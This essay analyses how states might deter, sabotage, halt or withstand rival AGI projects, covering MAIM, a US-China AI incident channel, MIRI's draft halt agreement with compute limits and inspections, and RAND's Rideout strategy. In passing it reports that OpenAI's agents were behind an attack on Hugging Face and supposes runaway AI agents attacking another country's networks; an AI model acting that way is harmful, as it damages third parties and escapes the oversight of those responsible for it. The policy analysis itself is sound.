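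#### Security that leaves only missiles

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that better security can also make war more likely if it leaves rivals with only missiles. They add that deterrence could become unstable even if only some rivals were left in that position. A state may have good missiles but poor hackers, or its hackers may get in but be unable to do enough damage. Even in wars between states with strong cyber forces, few cyberattacks have had very large effects.

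This would remove the escalation ladder's two rungs between spying and bombing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a race to AGI would also raise the risk of nuclear escalation, and they do not claim to know whether racing or deterrence is more dangerous. They show that MAIM could fail violently, but not that the alternative would be safer.

### How leaders' beliefs could start or prevent an attack

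A government that wrongly believes its rival is about to become dominant has as much reason to attack as one that is right. The RAND political scientist Karl Mueller makes this point in a 2025 collection from Perry World House and RAND, edited by Mitre, Horowitz and colleagues. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree about where the danger comes from and how quickly states should move.

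James Fearon, a political scientist, argues in the collection that AGI will not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers, because a disarming strike would still be too complicated and too hard to test. He worries more that AGI will help small groups make biological, chemical and radiological weapons, and help people undermine other societies from within. A leader who accepted his argument would have much less reason to attack a rival's project before it succeeds. But Mueller's point still applies, because leaders who don't know or don't trust Fearon's argument could attack anyway.

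Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when states are unsure what their rivals can do and what they intend. She argues that a faster and more transparent race could make war less likely by shortening this period and giving states a shared understanding of the risks. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, thinks speed itself is the problem, because competitors cut corners on safety and security to go faster. He also warns that a state might strike first if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent.

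Kreps's argument depends heavily on transparency. A fast race in secret would shorten the uncertain period, but it would also shorten each opportunity to attack. Competitors who expect a decisive advantage have strong reasons for secrecy, so transparency would probably have to come from an agreement rather than from the race.

#### RAND's "Two Moonshots" exercise

RAND has tested how Americans might react to a sudden change in the race. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of an exercise called "Two Moonshots". A facilitator played the national security adviser, and participants discussed options and recommended a course of action to the president.

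Each run had two turns. In the first, American intelligence reported that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company asked for direct government support because it had passed a performance threshold that it said represented AGI.

Participants first had to judge whether China could meet its timetable and whether the American company asking for help had really built AGI. They wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage. They also debated what was holding companies back. Many recommended more investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving AI laboratories access to sensitive or classified data.

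Participants' answers depended strongly on whether they thought AGI would provide a first-mover advantage. Those who did wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Participants who thought falling behind China was the greater threat favoured speeding up American AI or countering Chinese progress. Those who worried more about threats to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Participants' estimates of how much time they had depended partly on how they defined AGI.

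The demand to bypass normal procedures is worrying because those procedures give sceptical analysts a chance to question an alarm. Predd and colleagues designed the exercise around American decisions, so it shows how the United States might begin to escalate but little about how China would respond. Participants in an exercise also don't face the consequences of their decisions. Still, two groups with the same intelligence could recommend opposite policies because they disagreed about a technology that did not exist yet. A Chinese government trying to predict the American response would have to guess which group the president would listen to.

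### Hotlines and incident notification

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The two governments set up a direct line the following year and used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, partly to explain the movements of their fleets. In 1971 they agreed to tell each other immediately about any accident that might lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon.

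A hotline requires equipment, people authorised to speak for their governments, and a willingness to answer, which is the hardest to guarantee. The American and Chinese defence ministries have had a telephone link since 2008, but China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

#### The American and Chinese channel

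The United States and China agreed in 2026 to set up a separate channel for AI. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. The first two summits produced agreements on trade, investment and better communication about AI risks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Shortly before the September summit, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides had agreed to open a hotline or "incident line" for AI safety incidents, as the Chinese news site Phoenix reported in *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026) ("US treasury secretary: China and US will continue discussing AI in Shenzhen").

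The governments announced the channel and a regular dialogue at the end of that summit. The White House described a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while China's State Council wrote "AI" in both places, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the dialogue is not limited to superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

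On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected officials to exchange good methods for testing advanced models before release. He still described the alert channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish, so it may not have been working yet.

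Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This goes further than a November 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the Shenzhen talks included the new understanding. China's official news agency quoted Xi only as saying that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

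Even a written version would leave a lot unsettled. A government could regard a hidden cyberattack on a training run as too small to count as a major operation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A human would then be involved in the decision without really making it.

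On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but he did not say what they would contain or when officials would negotiate them, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that China's summary of the talks promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for stable relations. Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, and the three governments agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

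These contacts took place while the technology dispute was getting worse. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. A crisis channel would be of little use if either side might suspend it in protest over chips.

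#### What the channel could do in a crisis

An AI channel would be most useful after an accident. If an American company lost control of AI agents and they began attacking Chinese networks, Washington could tell Beijing what had happened, give it technical details and help stop the agents. Washington would have to admit an embarrassing failure, but it would have a strong reason to be honest, because Beijing might otherwise take the accident for a deliberate attack.

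Sabotage is much harder to discuss. If Beijing asked whether the United States had spoiled a training run, Washington would deny it whether or not it was responsible, so Beijing would learn nothing. If Washington admitted the attack, it could explain that it was targeting only one project, but it would lose the protection of secrecy. A proven lie would also make later messages less believable, including truthful ones about accidents. States that want both covert sabotage and a useful hotline will have to decide which matters more.

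### Attacks that the attacker can undo

A state might limit the damage by choosing sabotage it can reverse. It could encrypt a project's files and keep the key, or interrupt a data centre's power supply without wrecking the machines. It could then offer to restore both once the owner agreed to talks.

Techniques for reversible sabotage exist, but the victim has to believe the attacker's offer to restore its files. NotPetya demanded a ransom for victims' files, although its makers had designed it so that nobody could recover them. A government that remembered this might assume its own files were gone for good. A developer with good backups could also restore the files itself, leaving the attacker with little to offer. No government has publicly promised to use only reversible methods.

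Hendrycks and colleagues mention a more cooperative version, "joint off-switches", with which several states together could disable a dangerous project. They describe chips that would need regular digital authorisation from their supplier to keep working. Two governments could use a similar system, in which large clusters would stop unless both continued to authorise them. No joint switch for national AI projects exists. Both governments would have to set one up before a crisis and trust that the other could not use it to cripple their economy during a war.

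### Inspections at short notice

A fast enough inspection could settle a false alarm. The Stockholm agreement of 1986 provided for inspections of military exercises in Europe, which the other side might have mistaken for preparations to invade. A government that had doubts about an exercise could demand an inspection, and the host country had to admit its inspectors within 36 hours. In August 1987 American officers used the agreement to inspect a Soviet exercise near Minsk.

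A similar arrangement for AI would need a list of large data centres, inspectors who could recognise a dangerous training run, and rules to protect trade secrets. Counting tanks in a field is much easier than finding out what a cluster of chips has been used for. The United States and China have no such arrangement, and a government that first proposed one during a crisis would probably run out of time to negotiate it.

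### Limits on targets

Rivals can agree on targets to avoid even if they expect to go on fighting. In 1988 India and Pakistan promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations. They have exchanged lists of these sites every January since 1992, including in years when their soldiers were fighting. States competing over AI could promise not to attack power stations that supply cities, data centres that hospitals and banks rely on, or AI researchers.

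The United States and China have no agreement of this kind on AI. Both supported UN norms in 2015 against states damaging one another's critical infrastructure in peacetime, but those norms are voluntary, and the hackers American agencies found in 2024 had apparently prepared to do such damage. A list of protected data centres would also give a government an obvious place to hide its most dangerous project.

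Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies to make such limits more practical, according to the summary of their paper by Kreps and colleagues' editors. They argue that ordinary arms control suits AI badly because military and civilian systems are so alike that inspectors would have to look deep into a state's military and economic secrets. The cartel would enforce visible differences between military and civilian systems, such as special hardware, watermarks or safety protocols. Companies might join to win government contracts and keep access to large markets. If the cartel worked, an attacker could tell more easily which systems to spare. But the intelligence recursion that most alarms supporters of MAIM might run on a private company's civilian hardware, where a military label would not identify it.

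### Pauses that save face

A leader may want to stop a project, or stop attacking one, but fear looking weak. In 1962 Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. Khrushchev could tell his colleagues that he had gained something in return for withdrawing his own missiles, and Kennedy did not have to defend the trade in public.

An AI crisis could end in a similar way. The leading state might suspend a training run for what it called additional safety tests, while its rival quietly ended its cyberattacks. They would need to agree on how long the pause would last, what work could continue, and how each would know that the other had kept its promise. Mueller lists this kind of reassurance as one way to prevent attacks on AGI projects, along with protecting the projects and threatening retaliation. Possible inducements include more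 openness and technology-sharing agreements.

The two governments have not arranged such a pause. Trump has said that the United States opposes anything that would "control or stifle" superintelligence, so he would find it hard to announce a halt after a Chinese threat. He might find it easier to announce one of his joint guardrails, with a pause in training as a condition.

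## A halt agreed between states and enforced by threat

Researchers at MIRI want governments to settle the terms of a pause in AI development in advance, because governments that waited for a crisis would have only days to negotiate them. States would agree to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, let inspectors check that they had stopped, and use force as a last resort against anyone who carried on.

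### MIRI's four scenarios

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI describe four ways governments might respond to advanced AI and rate the risk of four kinds of catastrophe in each.

| Scenario | What states do | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Build the means to stop AI development worldwide, then use it | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
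| US national project | The United States races for control of AI | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | Leave AI mostly to private companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Slow one another down by threats | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements. The draft agreement MIRI later published allows military strikes to enforce a halt, so their low rating for the risk of war assumes that states would seldom have to enforce it.

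Barnett and Scher define an "off switch" as the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop AI development on demand, which includes knowing where the chips are and who has the authority to shut them down. A halt is the decision to use it. They separate the two because building an off switch requires less agreement than halting. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely might still want to be able to shut down a rogue AI or a terrorist's project. They expect a halt to begin with a response to any immediate emergency, then a pause of months or years, then a moratorium that might last decades.

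If the United States had a long lead, it could stop first and use the time to negotiate. Stopping alone would be a sacrifice, so it would also show other governments that the United States was serious. With a short lead, the country would have to stop at the same time as China.

Barnett and Scher accept that threats of sabotage could keep AI below a dangerous level if each state could detect and disable a rival's project before the rival gained a decisive advantage. In 2025 they thought states probably could, because training the best models took many thousands of advanced chips, but they thought this might change. To preserve the balance, states might need to monitor one another so closely that they ended up with something like an off switch anyway. Barnett and Scher therefore study sabotage partly as a possible route to an agreement.

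### The draft agreement

MIRI's premise, restated in its *Summary* (2026), is that catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone, anywhere, builds superintelligence by present methods. On this premise, a halt has to cover every country. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that a halt by the United States alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A halt by the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years.

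A draft of 15 articles shows what a worldwide agreement could look like. The United States and China would form its Executive Council, which would act by consensus and could admit other states later. A technical body would run the inspections and adjust the limits, and either country could veto its decisions.

The limits apply to the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model:

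- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is banned.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only methods on an approved list.
- Below 10²², anyone may train a model without permission.
- Developers may train an existing model further, but with no more than 10²³ additional operations.

The ban would start slightly below the number of operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, about 3 × 10²⁴. That Chinese model was near the state of the art in August 2025. People could keep using it and others like it, but nobody could train a new model with as many operations. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They set the limit low partly because better algorithms will produce more capable models with the same number of operations.

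### From a chip count to an inspection

Inspectors can look for the chips that do the computing, since they can't see the computing itself. Under the draft, any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s must be kept in a declared and monitored building. Few individuals own 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second during training. A cluster of n chips therefore needs about

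C / (10¹⁵ × n) seconds

to perform C operations. Sixteen chips would take about a week to reach 10²², where monitoring starts, and two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴. The table shows how the time, the electricity use and the best means of detection change with the size of a hidden cluster. The power figures assume 700 watts for each chip and leave out cooling.

| Chips | Time to reach the ban | Power | Deadline for registering them | How another state might find them |
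|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 70 MW | Day 1 | Satellites, power use, sales records |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 7 MW | Day 1 | Satellites, power use, sales records |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 0.7 MW | Day 10 | Sales records, smuggling investigations |
| 100 | 117 days | 70 kW | Day 100 | Sales records, informants |
| 16 | 2 years | 11 kW | Year 2 | Sales records, informants |

For clusters of 10,000 chips or fewer, each deadline falls at about the time the chips could complete a banned training run. The largest clusters could finish one sooner, but intelligence agencies probably already know where most of them are.

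Suppose a state hides 10,000 chips in a warehouse. They draw seven megawatts through a substation, and nearly all of that power turns into heat. A rival's satellites detect the heat and the substation, and its analysts find no business there that would explain them. The rival asks for an explanation, which the host state must give within five days. If the answer is unconvincing, the Executive Council can order a "challenge inspection". The host state then has 24 hours to open the site, during which officials may search vehicles leaving it. Inspectors would recognise the racks and cooling equipment immediately.

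All this takes about a week, and the chips could have passed the limit in little more than a day. But a training run a hundred times larger than the limit, which is more likely to be dangerous, would take about four months. So finding the chips early matters more than catching the moment someone crosses the limit.

A serious weakness of the draft is that the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own territory, because the Council acts by consensus. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. They rely more on American and Chinese spying, which each country would promise not to obstruct. A veto would also look suspicious, but it would be weaker evidence of a violation than inspectors finding a room full of chips.

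Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Official sales records would not show where those chips are, so other states would have to rely on informants and investigations of the smuggling networks to find them.

Inspectors at declared sites would have to distinguish training from ordinary use of existing models. In 2025, training required chips to exchange much more data than running existing models did, so slow connections between chips could let a company serve customers but not train a large model. Where inspectors could not be sure, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Scher and colleagues estimate that reliable remote monitoring through the chips themselves is two to five years away. Until then, they expect inspectors to need continuous access to the buildings.

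### Limits on research

Counting chips will not work for long if researchers keep finding ways to use fewer of them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would need more than three years to train a model with 10²⁶ operations. After four years of such progress, it could train an equally capable model in about two weeks. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the required operations about sevenfold.

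The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods for general AI, ways to train a model on scattered chips, and more efficient AI chips. Researchers could still work on medical diagnosis, drug discovery or robots for particular tasks.

To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in selected organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make such monitoring conceivable. But they acknowledge that a handful of people developing a different kind of AI on ordinary computers would be much harder to find. This is the hardest part of the agreement to verify, and it matters more the longer a halt lasts.

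### What agreement adds to a threat

David Abecassis had argued that MAIM lacked a clear red line. The draft, which he helped write, sets one at a number of operations that every member has accepted. Anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, so an accuser does not have to prove the developer's intent.

Inspections make a breach easier to detect, and the threat of force makes it less attractive. A state that wants to keep its promise also has less reason to fear that restraint will leave it vulnerable to a rival if it can check that the rival is holding back too. MAIM's supporters also favour inspections, but they expect states to accept them out of fear of sabotage, whereas MIRI wants states to agree on them first.

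The draft calls the use of force a "Protective Action". Any member with credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. Except in an emergency, it would first have to try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It would also have to state publicly what it was attacking, why, and what would make it stop, unless security required a delay. It could not annex or permanently occupy territory. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

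Under these rules, the target can end the attack by giving up or destroying the chips. The rules also require the attacker to explain its aims, which secret sabotage leaves unclear. Abecassis compares the arrangement to a defensive military alliance, in which former enemies join forces against a more urgent danger.

### States that refuse or leave

States outside the agreement could not normally buy AI chips or the machines that make them. They could rent chips in member countries, where inspectors would monitor their use, though members could forbid these rentals too. A state that had never signed could still face sanctions or an attack if it tried to build superintelligence.

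A member could leave after giving 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or hand them over to the Council's control. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this might fail. North Korea, for example, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, built nuclear weapons and endured the sanctions. The researchers suggest stronger measures that negotiators could add, such as switches that would let the United States and China each permanently disable the other's clusters, or a version of Hendrycks and colleagues' chip authorisation that several governments would control.

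#### What middle powers could do

Most countries are neither superpowers nor likely outlaws. The draft offers them AI chips and protection from superintelligence built by others, but little influence. They could suggest amendments and join the Council's discussions if invited, but the Council could change the agreement without their votes. A country that disliked the new rules could leave, but it would have to give up its chips.

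Some middle powers could bargain for more. AI chips depend on Dutch chipmaking machines, Taiwanese processors, and fast memory. Two or three companies make most of that memory, and two of them are in South Korea. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without signing, as it does for its nuclear facilities. They also think the Council might admit states with this kind of leverage.

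Such states could use it even if Washington and Beijing refused to halt. By withholding machines and memory together, they could slow the growth of both countries' computing power. But existing chips would keep working for several years, and the suppliers would have to withstand pressure from their two most powerful customers.

Middle powers could also act as hosts. One option in the draft is to move important AI infrastructure to third countries, where the host or others could seize or destroy it if its owner left the agreement. This would give the host power over a superpower's AI, but also give the superpower a reason to threaten the host.

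### Ending the halt

The agreement has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting its restrictions once alignment researchers have had years of success in solving problems and agree on which methods work. Before then, states would also need strong protection against misuse and a cautious AI project under worldwide monitoring. Leaders might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power.

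These conditions are suggestions in the commentary, and the articles do not oblige anyone to lift the halt once states meet them. The United States and China would both have to agree to relax the limits, so either could prolong the halt alone. That protects against lifting the halt hastily, but it would also let a country keep the halt in place because it benefited from it. States might also be unable to maintain a halt long enough to meet the conditions.

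### Would the powers sign, and could anyone make them comply?

Hendrycks and colleagues rejected a voluntary moratorium before MIRI published its draft. They argued that armed forces want the capabilities a moratorium would ban, and that states would break a treaty that nobody could verify or enforce. MIRI's draft largely answers the second objection on paper, since it provides for inspections and the use of force.

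The answer is convincing when the cheater is a small state, which would struggle to resist the United States and China together. It is much weaker when one of those two cheats. If China secretly exceeded the limits, the United States would have to sabotage or bomb the data centres of a nuclear power, much as it would under MAIM. China would have promised not to treat this as provocation, but a government that had already broken the limits might break that promise too. The agreement would give Washington better evidence and a clearer justification, but it would not make a Chinese counterattack any less destructive.

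The first objection is that the powers might not sign. Scher and colleagues wrote that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. When Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) republished the proposal in conference proceedings in July 2026, they still saw no political will for it. They expect this to change if leaders believe that the chance of extinction is even 10 per cent, and propose starting with easier steps, such as joint declarations and secure lines of communication. The channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 is one such step. But Trump's opposition to any slowdown is hard to reconcile with a ban on training a new model the size of DeepSeek-V3.

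The United States would also give up its lead in AI. Scher and colleagues list this as a drawback, along with the lost benefits of new models and the risk that inspectors leak secrets. They argue that a race would be worse, but this will persuade only someone who shares much of their view of the danger.

Others fear the power of those who would enforce a halt. Officials could use records of chips and researchers to spy on people for other reasons, and a false claim about superintelligence could serve as a pretext for war. The draft requires the Council to review every attack and allows it to punish unjustified ones. But if the Council needed consensus for this as well, the United States and China could each block condemnation of its own attacks.

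Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence would concentrate power far more. They think perhaps one to ten people would control it on the present course. Barnett and Scher add that a halt run by several states would be less dangerous than one imposed by a single victorious country. Both comparisons are reasonable if superintelligence is near, but if it is decades away, the world would be accepting the enforcers' power now to avoid a much more distant danger.

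### Pacing the Frontier

People who build AI have asked for a milder version of the off switch. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of companies developing frontier AI published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Amodei was among them. More than 1,300 had signed by 4 August, when Congressman Josh Gottheimer supported the letter in *STATEMENT* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

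The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They wanted these tools to be ready in case slowing down became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Their request is similar to Barnett and Scher's request that states preserve the option to halt, and it does not commit anyone to using that option.

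A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A company that slows down alone may lose ground to the others, which helps explain why employees turned to the government.

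Scher and colleagues think it would be dangerous to prepare the tools and then wait. Their draft mainly controls training because it assumes that existing models cannot do much to advance AI research by themselves, which they thought was probably true in August 2025. Once someone has trained a model that can automate AI research, inspectors also have to check what people are using it for, which is much harder than checking whether they are training a new one. The employees' letter says that leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If the companies are right, limits on training may soon not be enough.

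## Preparing to withstand a rival's breakthrough

A halt requires Washington and Beijing to agree, and sabotage requires a government to attack before it can be sure of the danger. A government might avoid both problems by preparing to survive its rival's success. Frelinger and Mueller propose this for the United States in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026). Both work at RAND, where Mueller had already co-written a criticism of MAIM, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), with Iskander Rehman and Michael Mazarr.

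Under Rideout, the United States would keep developing AI, but its first priority would be to avoid a strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology took. The plan is not designed to win the race to AGI or to slow it down.

### The belief that the winner takes all

Frelinger and Mueller think the danger comes largely from what governments expect. A government that expects the first state with AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage has reason to race, and to sabotage or attack a rival that is ahead, even if that expectation is wrong. In RAND's "Two Moonshots" exercise, participants who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response.

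An unsigned blog critique, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), lists the five assumptions that Frelinger and Mueller reject as a basis for policy. The United States would have to reach AGI first, gain the benefits quickly and keep its advantage. Its rivals would have to refrain from preventive attacks, and American society would have to cope with the disruption. If each assumption had an independent 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about one in three.

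In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), a podcast interview, Mueller compared the transition to shooting rapids, where surviving is a large part of the task and the crew doesn't control the current. He thinks governments have only limited influence over how fast AI advances and can't see far ahead. Frelinger added that the transition could last much longer than some people imagine, because AI will develop unevenly and reach different fields at different times.

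### What made nuclear forces safer

In nuclear strategy, "rideout" meant being resilient enough that a government did not have to respond at once to a nuclear launch against it. A RAND team led by Albert Wohlstetter found that, in the early 1950s, a Soviet surprise attack could have destroyed many American bombers on their overseas bases. A government in that position has reason to launch before it loses its forces, and its rival has reason to strike even earlier.

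In the 1960s the United States put missiles on submarines and in hardened silos, and by the end of the decade Soviet forces had also become much harder to destroy. Each side could now retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, an ability Nikita Lalwani calls a secure second strike in her interview with 80,000 Hours. Frelinger said this made errors and misunderstandings less dangerous, because leaders no longer had to treat each decision as a matter of life and death.

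The improvement depended on both sides having such forces, and the years in which only one side feels safe can be very dangerous. In 1962 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said publicly that the balance would be more stable once Soviet forces could also survive an attack. That October, the Soviet Union still had few missiles that could reach the United States from its own territory, and the two countries nearly went to war over the missiles it had sent to Cuba.

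*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that deterrence also held because no single improvement in missiles was large and sudden enough to overturn it. The paper considers what might have happened if the United States had acquired a fully developed intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. Washington would have been strongly tempted to strike before Moscow could diversify its forces, and Moscow would have been tempted to attack first. A fast intelligence recursion could create a similar situation, so the Cold War is a better guide to a slow transition than to a sudden one.

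### What the United States would build

Frelinger and Mueller's strategy is to make the AI ecosystem more resilient, so that an attack would disrupt American progress less, and to develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons as they appear.

According to the *Analytical Evaluation Report*, the measures for the first part include hardening, redundancy, dispersal and protection for personnel. Each deals with a different weakness:

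- Hardening makes a site more difficult to damage, for example through stronger computer security or better-protected power equipment.
- Redundancy provides spares, such as a second power supply or another cluster that can take over a training run.
- Dispersal spreads chips over many sites. The Iranian drones that disabled two of Amazon's three zones in the UAE showed how much a country can lose when its sites are few and within reach of the same attack.
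- Protection for personnel makes it harder to kill, kidnap or blackmail the researchers who could rebuild a project.

For the second part, the critique describes two new bodies. A National Intelligence Center for AI would track rivals' AI development and look for military uses that could upset the balance. A Strategic AI Response Agency would help produce countermeasures quickly, working with the Strategic Capabilities Office, a Pentagon office that finds new uses for existing weapons. For instance, if the intelligence centre learned that China was testing a new sensor for finding submarines, the response agency could start work on decoys before the Chinese navy deployed it.

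One objection in the critique is that RAND doubts whether a state can tell when a rival is close to AGI, yet relies on an intelligence centre to recognise dangerous applications in time. This is a real problem for cyberweapons, which leave few outward signs. It is less serious for many other weapons, which are easier to detect because a new sonar has to go to sea and a fleet of drones needs factories. Wrongly believing that a rival has a new weapon also does less harm under Rideout, where a government wastes money on countermeasures, than under MAIM, where it might bomb a harmless data centre.

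The critique also doubts that new agencies would speed up the response, since they often add delays and compete with existing ones. It also disputes Frelinger and Mueller's description of Rideout as relatively cheap. A data centre held in reserve for an emergency earns little, and engineers who are protecting a system are not improving it. Jackson (2026) sees less conflict between protection and competitiveness, arguing in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience and risk management should be core elements of a competitive AI strategy. Extra security spending would probably seem worthwhile to a company that had lost six months' work to sabotage, but it would leave a company that was never attacked slightly behind for no benefit.

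Other RAND researchers want resilience to extend beyond AI companies. *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) defines resilience as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover, and proposes it as the central goal of AI policy. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes seven games in which China exploited Americans' anger about AI taking their jobs, then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. It warns that the usual diplomatic, economic and cyber responses might be inadequate. Players struggled to tell protest from foreign influence and to identify the attacker in time, so the recommendations include retraining workers and improving coordination between federal and state officials.

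### Why resilience could reduce the pressure to attack

A government that could withstand its rival's breakthrough has less to gain from preventing it. It also has less reason to attack if the attack would probably fail. Each side can then worry less about being attacked, which makes it easier for both to wait for better evidence.

The invented numbers from the earlier example of a closing window show how these effects combine. Attacking still costs the government 30, and p is still the probability that the rival's project will lead to dominance. But the loss if this happens, L, and the chance that an attack would stop the project, s, can now vary. Attacking pays only if

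s × p × L > 30.

The table shows how high p must be before attacking pays.

| Loss if the rival succeeds (L) | Attack works 70% of the time | Attack works 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 43% | 60% |
| 70 | 61% | 86% |
| 50 | 86% | Never pays |
| 40 | Never pays | Never pays |

A government can lower L by strengthening its own society and armed forces, and a project's owner can lower s by protecting its data centres. If the United States took both measures, it would be less inclined to attack China, and a Chinese attack on American projects would be less likely to work. But China would still have as much to lose from an American breakthrough. To reduce that loss, China would have to become more resilient too, and Washington would have to welcome the change, as McNamara did with Soviet nuclear forces.

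The second part of Rideout could even increase China's fear. Better missile defences or ways to track Chinese submarines might threaten China's deterrent, though decoys that protect American submarines do not. A government that wanted to reassure its rival would have to choose countermeasures that protect its own forces without weakening the rival's deterrent.

Resilience also affects the decision to race. In the model by Abraham and her co-authors, a country facing a slower rival accelerates if (0.5 − x)(A − B) exceeds the added danger, c. With the earlier numbers, the left side was 20 and c was 10, so the country would race. If resilience raised B, the value of being second, from 20 to 70, the left side would fall to 7.5, and the country would do better to hold back as long as its rival did, though it would still race if its rival was racing. If better preparation also reduced the expected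 damage from accidents and war, so that c fell to 5, racing would become worthwhile again. Resilience therefore does most to discourage racing when it makes second place tolerable without making the race seem safe.

### The dispute over protecting AI projects

Hendrycks and colleagues ask states to leave their AI projects vulnerable enough for rivals to disable, whereas Frelinger and Mueller want to protect the AI ecosystem. Both use Cold War analogies but compare a data centre to different things.

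Supporters of MAIM see a secure data centre as similar to a missile defence, because its owner could pursue dominance without fearing the response. Mazarr instead compares it to a missile force that can survive a first strike. He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, which depended on neither side being able to disarm the other rather than on a constant threat to attack first.

Neither comparison fits well. A silo protects a missile without making it more powerful, but a secure building could allow an AI project to complete an intelligence recursion. But a data centre may also support hospitals, banks and military logistics, and a country that fears losing all of these at once has reason to act hastily in a crisis. A rival has little reason for alarm when a country protects ordinary services, power stations and nuclear command systems, but much more when it protects a site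 that could run a recursion, and that same site may also provide the ordinary services.

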